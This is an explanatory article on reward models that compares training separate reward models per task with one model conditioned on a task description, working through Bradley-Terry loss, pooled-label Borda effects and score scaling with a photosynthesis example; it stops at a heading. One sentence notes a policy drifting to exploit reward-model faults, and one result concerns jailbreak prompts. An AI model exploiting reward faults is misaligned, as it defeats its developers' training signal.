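# Prompting one reward model with task descriptions versus training a separate reward model for each task

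## What is a reward model, and where can a task description enter it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers to a request. People compare thousands or millions of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use it to score far more answers than people could read, either to select the best ones or to train a language model to write better ones. Using a reward model for training in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

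Which answer is better depends on what the answer is for, and one developer often needs answers rated by several standards. For the chat models of *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The alternative is to train a single reward model and give it each answer along with a task description, a text that states what to rate and by what standard. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open Chinese language models, presents this design as a replacement for Llama 2's separate models.

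Suppose the request is "Explain photosynthesis" and there are two answers. The short one says that plants use sunlight to make their food out of water and air. The detailed one names chlorophyll, separates the light-dependent reactions from the Calvin cycle and gives the balanced equation. A teacher looking for the answer that "suits a young child" would correctly choose the short one, and an examiner who wants an answer "complete enough for an exam" would correctly choose the detailed one.

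### From choices to scores

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one request and a label for the one a person preferred. Comparisons are easier to collect than scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, reports that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Labellers can also rank several answers at once. Those working on OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

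To turn choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, shows the step from there to a reward model: write each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, and divide through. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, this gives

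$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the model's weights so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the label comes from the teacher, so the short answer is $y_w$. If the model scores the short answer 1.5 and the detailed one 0.5, the difference $\Delta$ is 1, the predicted chance of the teacher's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores, the chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With the scores swapped, the chance falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$, so a pair changes the weights a lot when the model orders it wrongly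 and very little when the model already orders it correctly by a wide margin.

Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing here, because pairwise data identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. If we add a task description $d$ to the input, the score becomes $r(d,x,y)$. If the words "suits a young child" raised every answer's score by the same amount, the increase would cancel out of the difference and the ranking would not change. A description can therefore change a judgement only by moving the scores of the two answers by different amounts. The loss also doesn't tie the scale under one description to the scale under another, so a score of 2 for suiting a child and a score of 2 for exam completeness need not mean equal quality.

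Developers put the scores to use in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a request, the reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring answer wins. In policy training, the scores change the language model itself, which in this role takes the name "policy". The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

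where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The penalty, whose strength is $\tau$, is there because a policy that drifts too far can exploit faults in the reward model. The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$: if one answer scores $\tau$ higher than another, training multiplies its odds against that other answer by $e$, or about 2.7. The two uses are close relatives. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n sampling asymptotically optimises the same penalised objective. In both, the comparison that counts is among answers to one request, so the arbitrary constant in the scores does no harm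 in principle.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a single number. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's word-predicting layer with a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score. A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes its judgement as text, often after some reasoning. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its usual input as one string containing a description of the judging task, the request and two answers. Training raises the probability of the correct verdict, "A" or "B". The generative format therefore already has a place for a task description, while the standard scalar input contains only the request and the answer, so someone has to add the description to the text. The evidence on which kind judges better is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained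 one of each on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model ranked answers much more accurately, but it lost most of its lead when its verdict probabilities were used as rewards in policy training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that generative models improved far more when scaled up to 32 billion. Part of the disagreement may come from the data, because Wang and colleagues used a dataset with human-written reasons for each choice, which a generative model can learn from but the scalar model's Bradley-Terry loss does not use.

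### What "task" can mean

Researchers use the word "task" for at least three things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Sometimes "task" means the kind of work requested, such as summarising or solving a mathematics problem. *InternLM2 Technical Report* lists dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output among the fields in its preference data. A reader can generally tell the kind of work from the request alone.

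In other papers, a task is a standard for judging answers, and changing the standard can change how the same answers rank. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers excerpts from novels, each with four possible continuations, and asked them to pick the "positive and happy" one in one experiment and the "vividly descriptive" one in another. Helpfulness and safety in *Llama 2* are also standards, as are the two photosynthesis tasks. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give more examples in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*: the better reply to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better reply to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor.

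The person whose judgement the model predicts can also vary. The plain Bradley-Terry loss assumes that all labellers share one set of preferences, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods in effect treat disagreement among labellers as noise. Even after Ziegler and colleagues gave their hired labellers written instructions and about 100 worked comparisons, the researchers and labellers picked the same continuation only 38 percent of the time on the sentiment task, where guessing among the four options gives 25 percent. Liu and colleagues argue that a modeller therefore has to decide whether to estimate the preferences of the average person, a subgroup or an individual, or some robust compromise.

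The photosynthesis example shows that the standard is separate from the judge. A teacher who picks the answer that suits a seven-year-old is applying a standard on someone else's behalf. If a class of seven-year-olds voted for their favorite explanation, the judge would be different, and they might well choose a funnier one. A description can cover either case, since a developer can write "rate as this user would" and attach a profile. Pitis and colleagues found that one such profile can be used for a range of comparisons, and that a model can infer it well from as few as 16 to 32 of the user's choices.

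### The request and the description

Papers often call both the request and the description a "prompt", which hides an important difference. The request is the user's message, and the policy answers it. The description goes to the reward model. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, keep the two apart in their notation: the score is a function $S(P, Q, X)$ of a principle $P$, a request $Q$ and an answer $X$. (A principle is a description of one or a few sentences. One of theirs asks for clear, concise language without jargon, which would do nicely for the young child.)

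A request and a task description are both just text to a reward model, but they differ in which other models receive them. InternLM2's policy training runs four models side by side, and *InternLM2 Technical Report* specifies that only the reward model receives the description, which is added to the request and answer. Because the policy doesn't receive it, a policy trained under "suits a young child" would learn to explain photosynthesis simply to everyone, even when the request doesn't call for it. If the user had written "Explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old", the standard would be part of the request, and the policy could learn to simplify only when asked.

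Pitis and colleagues treat the boundary as movable. In their formal model, a user's request states only part of their intent, and any added context $z$ narrows down the rest, whoever supplies it. They argue for adding context because a reward model's error then splits into two parts, one from getting the context wrong and one from misjudging the answers given the context. If a reward model judges answers well once it has the right context, most of the remaining work is finding that context.

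### Five designs

In all of these systems, someone describes the task, at least to the people who label the data. The designs differ in whether the description is also part of the reward model's input.

When a separate reward model is trained for each rating task, only the labellers see the task description. Ziegler and colleagues put "vividly descriptive" into the labelling instructions, but the reward model received only excerpts and continuations, so the standard was stored in its weights through training. Whoever runs the system has to pick the right model for each task. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the choice depends on the dataset. Each general query belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the matching reward model scores the answer.

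A pooled reward model trains on data from several tasks, with nothing in its input to indicate which task a pair came from. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) includes such a model as a baseline, with a single set of added weights trained on the choices of all labellers. A pooled model receives the same input for the teacher's task and the examiner's, so it gives the same score for both.

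A conditioned reward model receives the task description as part of its input, during both training and use. InternLM2's reward model is a scalar example, and RewardAnything is a generative one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) also defines the reward as a function of the request, the answers and a set of principles.

Some designs fall between separate models and a single one, sharing most of their weights across tasks and switching a small part. That part is usually an adapter, a small set of added weights that specialises the shared model for one task; LoRA is the common type. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) fits a reward model to each user by training about 4.6 million weights on top of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The choice of adapter can come from a person, a user account or a router, which is a small model that sorts inputs. *DMoERM* (2024) uses a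 router trained on category labels to send each input to an expert for that kind of work. A router given only the request and answer would not help with the photosynthesis pair, because nothing in them distinguishes the child's task from the exam's.

In the last design, a developer prompts a general language model to judge, without any reward training. The best-known prompts come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The one for comparing two answers lists qualities to consider, such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and tells the model to disregard the answers' length and order. Newer systems rely more on the text. *Open Rubric System* (2026) leaves the judge model unmodified and edits the rubrics, which are descriptions written as lists of criteria. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives one criterion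 at a time and outputs "yes", "part" or "no", and the reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts.

For the photosynthesis example the inputs are as follows.

| Design | Input for "suits a young child" | Input for "complete enough for an exam" | Where the standard sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated models | Request and answer, to the child model | Request and answer, to the exam model | The weights of each model |
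| Pooled model | Request and answer | Exactly the same | Nowhere; the weights hold a blend |
| Conditioned model | "Prefer answers that suit a young child", request, answer | "Prefer answers complete enough for an exam", request, answer | The text, which training has taught the model to use |
| Shared model with adapters | Request and answer, with the child adapter on | Request and answer, with the exam adapter on | The adapter's weights |
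| Prompted general model | Judging instructions with the child standard, request, both answers | Judging instructions with the exam standard, request, both answers | The text alone |

The conditioned model and the prompted general model can receive identical input, and when the conditioned model is generative, their outputs look alike too. But the conditioned model has been trained on example judgements made under task descriptions, while the general model relies on whatever its ordinary training taught it about following instructions.

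## Why does a reward model need to be told the task at all?

A reward model trained on pooled data without task descriptions can't distinguish the teacher's task from the examiner's. This does little harm as long as both tasks rank the answers the same way. When the rankings conflict, the model still has to learn a single gap between the two answers' scores, and that gap can be wrong even as a compromise between the tasks.

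### What a pooled model learns from conflicting labels

Let the gap be the detailed answer's score minus the short answer's. Suppose that 70 percent of the labels for this pair come from the teacher's task, where the true gap is −1, and 30 percent from the examiner's, where it is +4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher's labels favour the detailed answer at a rate of $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ and the examiner's at a rate of $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. A pooled model's training data contain only the mixture:

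$$0.7 \times 0.269 + 0.3 \times 0.982 = 0.483.$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted rate equals the observed one, so the model learns a gap of $\ln(0.483/0.517)$, or about −0.07. The average true gap, weighted by the same shares, is $0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 4 = +0.5$. If we treat the true scores as utilities, meaning how much each answer is worth under each task, the detailed answer has a clearly higher average utility, but the pooled model scores the short one slightly higher.

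The reversal happens because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps. Raising the examiner's gap from 4 to 8 increases the average gap to +1.7, but the examiner's rate rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997, which brings the mixture to 0.488. However large the examiner's gap, the detailed answer would not get past one half. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the average of several logistic rates is not the logistic function of the average gap, and that treating the two as equal is a poor approximation when gaps vary a lot from group to group.

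The pooled model also learns almost nothing from this pair. Its ranking matches 52 percent of the labels, and its average loss is 0.69, which to two decimals equals that of a model that always predicts 50 percent. A model given the task for each label could match 81 percent of the labels and reduce the average loss to 0.43.

More labels without task information would not help, because a choice rate of 0.483 could come from this mixture, where the average gap is +0.5, or from labellers who all have a gap of −0.07. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this ambiguity arises whenever the function from gaps to choice rates is non-linear, even for one request with two answers. If the data record the task behind each label, the ambiguity between the tasks disappears, because the two rates, 0.269 and 0.982, can each be converted to the gap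 for that task.

Whether average utility is the right measure is debatable. A gap of 4 means that people choose very consistently, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the choice matters four times as much. Shirali and colleagues defend the average by arguing that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, up to a constant, ranks answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits the preference data. But the dispute hardly matters when the hidden groups are rating tasks. The teacher needs the child's ranking and the examiner needs the exam ranking, so a blend is no use to either of them, however well its weights are chosen.

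### The voting rule inside the loss

Requests usually have more than two possible answers, and the blend can be described exactly in that case. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the standard the labeller applied. They prove that Bradley-Terry training combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the chance that it beats another answer drawn at random, averaged over all the contexts.

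Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take one request, assume unlimited comparisons, and let every answer have its own freely adjustable score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labels, from all tasks together, that favour answer $y$ over answer $z$. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which works out to

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

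The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side depends on $y$ only through its score and increases with that score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and for pooled data they generally don't.

With only two answers, the Borda count reduces to a majority of the labels, which is why 0.483 decided the photosynthesis case. With three or more, the order of two answers can depend on how often a third appears in the comparisons. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common groups value the first answer at 6 and 3, the second at 1 and 9, and the third at 4 each. The second answer has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 and 4. The Borda count also ranks the second above the first when the third makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers, but it ranks the first above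 the second when the third makes up 4 percent. Shirali and colleagues also estimated group preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing how the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 20 percent of them.

The Borda count also favours answers that nobody much objects to. In another example from the same paper, one group strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Similarly, an explanation of photosynthesis that is too technical for the child and not detailed enough for the exam could rank first when preferences are pooled.

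Hidden context does less harm when it adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order then matches the order of average utility. A tired or careless labeller may add roughly this kind of noise, but a change of task systematically shifts the utility of detailed and simple answers in opposite directions. When Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled one dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the resulting model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to trick a model into harmful answers), compared with 4 percent for a model trained on the harmlessness labels alone.

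A reward model can pick up signs of such a mixture without any description. Distributional preference learning trains a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. These ranges can be used to calculate how much of the variation in utility the visible input explains. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined. In another version, scoring each answer by the low end of its range brought the jailbreak figure down to 13 percent. The method is useful when nobody recorded which task the labels came from. But a wide range for the detailed photosynthesis answer would show only that the labels conflict, and the teacher still wouldn't know which end of the range to use.

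### Splitting the error in two

Pitis and colleagues derive their two-part split of the error from the opposite design, a system that keeps the contexts apart. It estimates how likely each context is, judges the answers within each one, and only then averages. Let $p_z$ be the true weight of context $z$ for a request and $\Delta_z$ the true gap between two answers in that context, with hats for the system's estimates. The error in the overall gap is

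$$\Big|\sum_z p_z\Delta_z - \sum_z \hat p_z\hat\Delta_z\Big|.$$

Add and subtract $\sum_z p_z\hat\Delta_z$ inside the bars and regroup the terms:

$$\Big|\sum_z p_z(\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z(p_z-\hat p_z)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z-\hat p_z|.$$

The inequality holds because the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. The first term on the right is the error in judging the answers. The second is the error in estimating the context, weighted more heavily where the system computes a large gap.

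For the photosynthesis pair, let the true weights be 0.7 and 0.3 and the true gaps −1 and 4, as before. Suppose a system estimates the weights as 0.5 and 0.5 and the gaps as −0.8 and 3.5. Its overall gap is $0.5 \times (-0.8) + 0.5 \times 3.5 = 1.35$ where the truth is 0.5, an error of 0.85. The two parts of the bound are

$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 0.2 + 3.5 \times 0.2 = 0.86,$$

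which add up to 1.15. The bound is looser than the actual error because the system understates both preferences, and since they point in opposite directions, those two errors almost cancel. Nearly all of the 0.85 comes from the wrong weights.

A task description removes the need to guess weights. When told that the task is exam completeness, this system estimates a gap of 3.5. The true gap is 4, and the error of 0.5 comes entirely from judging the answers. If the system wrongly assumed the child's task, it would estimate −0.8, an error of 4.8.

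The pooled model's gap of −0.07 is the average of −1 and 4 with weights of about 0.81 and 0.19. The model doesn't estimate these weights, but it behaves as if the teacher's task made up 81 percent of the labels instead of 70.

A context can contain more or less detail. With no context, all the difficulty lies in judging the answers. At the other extreme, as Pitis and colleagues point out, the context could be "The preferred response is", followed by the answer itself. Judging would then be trivial, but finding the right context would be as hard as writing the answer. They conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. The bound doesn't guarantee that a short description strikes a good balance. That depends on whether one description can settle many comparisons and whether the model uses it.

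### One conditioned model or a set of dedicated ones

A conditioned model and a set of dedicated models both avoid the pooled model's problem, and in an idealised setting they come to the same thing. Let $w_d$ be the share of labels collected under description $d$. The conditioned model's loss is then a weighted sum of separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_d w_d\,\mathcal{L}_d\big(r(d,\cdot,\cdot)\big).$$

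$\mathcal{L}_d$ is the loss that a dedicated model for task $d$ would minimise. If the conditioned model is flexible enough to change its scores under one description without changing its scores under another, its optimum minimises each $\mathcal{L}_d$ separately. Each task's share of the labels then doesn't affect the optimum, so a task with 30 percent of the labels gets the same ranking as it would from its own model. Conversely, a set of dedicated models plus a rule that picks one for each description is itself a function of description, request and answer.

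The two designs also share whatever errors remain. If examiners disagree about what counts as complete, both produce the Borda ranking of the examiners' preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) stresses that real preference rates may not fit the Bradley-Terry form, and a task description does not correct that.

Any practical difference therefore has to come from the ways real training falls short of this ideal, and the most obvious is that labels are scarce. A dedicated exam model could learn only from the examiner's 30 percent, although much of what it needs, such as the ability to judge whether a statement about chlorophyll is true, is also useful to the teacher. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. One model for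 everyone is biased because preferences differ, but training separate models leaves each with less data, which makes them noisy.

They share part of the model across people, writing the reward for person $i$ as $\langle \psi(y), \theta_i\rangle$, where $\psi$ turns an answer into a short list of features and $\theta_i$ says how much each feature counts for that person. Everyone's labels help train $\psi$, and only the person's own labels are needed to fit $\theta_i$. The guarantee requires that the true reward has this form and that people's weightings vary enough to reveal every feature. A model conditioned on a task description can work similarly, with the description in effect setting the weights.

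*Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) explains why sharing reduces the data needed in a related setting, where an algorithm learns several decision tasks by trial and error. Solving $M$ tasks independently requires learning $M$ feature functions, each from only its own task's data, whereas a single shared function can be learned from the data for every task. The measured gain for reward models can be modest. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* trains an adapter for each labeller, sharing one of the adapter's two matrices across all labellers. On a dataset of summary comparisons, this method predicted 74.65 percent of choices correctly with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.25 percent for the best earlier method.

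Sharing one reward model across tasks can make it less accurate when capacity is limited. A real reward model can't adjust the score of one answer without affecting others, because all the scores come from the same weights. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that under this restriction a model can misrank a pair on which every labeller agrees. Training minimises the total loss over all comparisons, so the best overall fit may get the unanimous pair wrong in order to get more numerous or more influential pairs right. The cleanest version of the proof concerns scores that are linear in fixed features, and a large network with all its weights in training is much more flexible. Still, a model that serves many tasks has to fit more comparisons with the same weights, so it is worth measuring how much the tasks interfere with one another.

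The conditioned model's scores may also fail to respond to the description, a weakness that dedicated models lack. In the extreme case, where $r(d,x,y)$ is the same for every $d$, it is a pooled model again and the photosynthesis gap returns to −0.07. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models' scores sometimes didn't reflect even bluntly worded criteria. A dedicated child model avoids this problem because it has only one standard, though someone can still send it the examiner's answers by mistake.

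### When the request already reveals the task

Some requests already make the standard clear. The pooled rate for a request $x$ is $\sum_d p(d \mid x)\,\sigma(\Delta_d)$, where $p(d \mid x)$ is the share of its labels that come from task $d$. If the request is "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", practically every label rewards a correct solution, so one share is close to 1 and the sum reduces to roughly a single term. With enough data, pooled, conditioned and dedicated models would then all learn the same gap. The same holds for "Explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old". Pitis and colleagues found that added context brought little improvement on one benchmark where the requests were already clear.

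A description that names only the kind of work, such as "this is a coding question", may add nothing a capable model couldn't work out from the prompt. A description that states the grading standard or who is judging is more likely to matter, because two people can write the same prompt and want different answers.

A description also adds little when all the tasks rank the answers alike. If the teacher's gap were +1 instead of −1 and the examiner's stayed at +4, the pooled rate would be 0.806, which corresponds to a gap of 1.43. Neither task has exactly that gap, but the order is right for both, which is enough for selecting the best answer. The difference could still matter in policy training, where the size of the gap determines how far the odds shift.

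A reward model may not learn to use a description that repeats what the request already shows. Suppose every training example with the description "suits a young child" also has a request that mentions a child. The model can then fit the labels perfectly without the description, so training won't push it to use the description. The fault would appear only when someone paired the description with a request that doesn't mention a child, such as "Explain photosynthesis". The remedy is to include training examples where the same request and answers appear under different descriptions with opposite labels.

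### Scores without a common zero

Telling the model the task fixes the ranking within each task, but the scores still have no common scale across tasks. Because the loss depends only on differences, it stays the same if we add any function $c(d,x)$ of the description and the request to every score:

$$r'(d,x,y) = r(d,x,y) + c(d,x).$$

Training therefore leaves one arbitrary constant in the scores for each combination of task description and request. The constant shifts all of those scores equally, so the differences between them are still meaningful.

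The free constant can ruin a combination of scores from several descriptions. Suppose a textbook publisher wants an answer that is acceptable for both readers, so it judges each answer by the lower of its two scores. Adding 10 to every exam score in the table fits the training labels equally well but reverses the result.

| | Short answer | Detailed answer | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "suits a young child" | 1.5 | 0.5 | Short |
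| Score for "complete enough for an exam" | −2 | 2 | Detailed |
| Lower of the two | −2 | 0.5 | Detailed |
| Exam score with 10 added | 8 | 12 | Detailed |
| Lower of the two, with 10 added | 1.5 | 0.5 | Short |
| Sum, before and after | −0.5, then 9.5 | 2.5, then 12.5 | Detailed both times |

The sum is safe because the extra 10 raises both totals equally. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) describes the same problem in groups of reward models trained on the same task, where it makes the median and the minimum across models meaningless. Dedicated models have the problem too, so switching from one design to the other doesn't fix it.

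Several methods fix the constant. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This sets the level of the scores only by convention, since two terrible answers end up centred on zero just like two excellent ones. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same request under the same standard. Zero then means "as good as the reference", so scores are only as comparable across tasks as the references are.

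Another route is to collect labels that connect the separate scales. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different requests. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing the two groups. However, linking two descriptions is more awkward than linking two requests. Someone would have to judge whether the short answer suits a child better than the detailed one satisfies an examiner, and people may not be able to do that consistently. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid this problem, provided a 4 means the same thing under both descriptions.

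The loss doesn't determine the constant added to all of a request's scores, but in a trained network this constant isn't random, because the same weights produce the scores for every request. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how much information these score levels carry. It used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, to pick the best 30 percent of a pool of rated answers to many different requests. It then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same request, which doesn't change the rankings within a request. The selected answers got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, so the raw levels had evidently helped to tell requests with good answers from requests with poor ones. The test applied a single standard to all requests,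 so it doesn't show whether levels carry over from one task description to another. A developer who wants to set one cut-off score for several tasks would need to check it against ratings from each task.

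## How is a description built into a reward model?

To build a reward model that computes the score $r(d,x,y)$, a developer has to decide where in the input to put the description $d$, how to label data so that the model learns to use it, and which weights to train. The options range from putting the description in an ordinary language model's prompt, with no training, to training a model on more than a hundred thousand labelled pairs.

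### Scoring without reward training

The simplest option is the prompted general model, which needs only a grading prompt. The developer can take the verdict from the text the model writes or compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities to label training data. It calculates one answer's lead by subtracting the log-probability of the other answer's letter from that of its own, then averages the lead over both orders because models tend to favour one position. If the short photosynthesis explanation leads by 1.5 when it comes first and by 0.3 when it comes second, its average lead is 0.9.

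Grading prompts work well only with capable models. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a grading prompt on RewardBench, a set of 2,850 requests, each paired with a better and a worse answer. The model's accuracy averaged 50.0 percent across chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, which is chance level, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 85.2 percent. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports more recent averages over seven benchmarks. Two general models from one family, neither trained to judge, scored 52.1 percent at 7 billion parameters and 66.7 percent at 32 billion, and GPT-5 scored 74.6 percent.

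Small models judge much better when the score comes from the probabilities they assign to the answers. The reason lies in the exact solution to the policy-training objective, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ cancels between answers to one request. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, point out that the formula can be applied to any two language models by treating one as the trained version of the other. The "trained" version can even be the same model with a description in its prompt:

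$$r_d(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid d,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the short explanation has a log-probability of −60 with no description and −52 after "suits a young child", while the detailed one goes from −150 to −155. Subtracting the first value from the second gives scores of +8 and −5, so the short explanation ranks higher. The subtraction keeps the detailed explanation from being penalized for its length.

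Unfortunately, the subtraction also removes most of what makes an answer good or bad under any standard. A false sentence about chlorophyll is improbable with or without the description, so it lowers both terms by about the same amount and hardly changes the score. Xu and colleagues report in an appendix that this score, used with a safety instruction, picked the better answer in 82.3 percent of the safety pairs but in only 50 to 58 percent of pairs in the other categories. They tested two related Mistral models, one of them tuned on preferences, and don't say which one produced these figures.

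Their main method uses two different models, a stronger and a weaker one, and gives the description to both:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{strong}}(y \mid d,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{weak}}(y \mid d,x)}.$$

General quality no longer cancels out of the ratio, because the stronger model tends to favour better answers of every kind. Without an instruction, this ratio scored 82.4 percent on safety, 92.2 on chat, 60.5 on hard chat and 73.8 on reasoning. Adding a safety instruction and a worked example raised safety to 91.0, but it also raised reasoning to 87.7. An instruction about code and mathematics raised safety to 89.9, and the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" alone raised reasoning to 87.8. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having some instruction in the prompt, whatever standard it states.

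### Adding the description to a scalar model

To train a scalar model on descriptions, a developer can put the text in front of the request and otherwise follow the usual recipe, as InternLM2's developers did. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one more input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(d,x,y_w) - r(d,x,y_l)\big).$$

Both answers in a pair come with the same description, and the label marks which one is better according to that description. Training can update all the weights or only an adapter and the final layer.

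The description's position matters because, in most language models, a token's internal state doesn't depend on later tokens. If the description comes first, every state computed from the answer can depend on it. If it comes last, the states for the request and answer are the same under every description, and only the final tokens can select the information relevant to a particular description. Putting the description last takes less compute when one answer needs scores under many descriptions, because those states can be reused.

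The loss also shows why a model can ignore its description unless some labels flip with it. Take one pair of answers under two descriptions, and write the gap between their scores as $a+b$ under the first description and $a-b$ under the second. Here $a$ is the part of the gap that ignores the description, and $b$ is the description's effect. If the first answer is better under both descriptions, the total loss is

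$$-\log\sigma(a+b) - \log\sigma(a-b).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the slope of this loss is −1 with respect to $a$ and 0 with respect to $b$. Training raises $a$ and leaves $b$ alone, so the model learns which answer is better without learning to use the description. If the label flips, so that the second answer is better under the second description, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(a+b) - \log\sigma(b-a).$$

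Now the slope is 0 with respect to $a$ and −1 with respect to $b$, so training changes only $b$, the description's effect. A model that keeps $b$ at zero can do no better than chance on these pairs.

Flipped pairs have to be common, because if only 10 percent of the pairs flip, a model that ignores the descriptions can still match 95 percent of the labels. The descriptions also have to vary, because with only two of them, the model could treat "suits a young child" as an arbitrary tag for one set of labels without learning what the words mean. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of flipped pairs for this purpose, but other methods produce them as a by-product.

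### Sparrow: a model that receives one rule at a time

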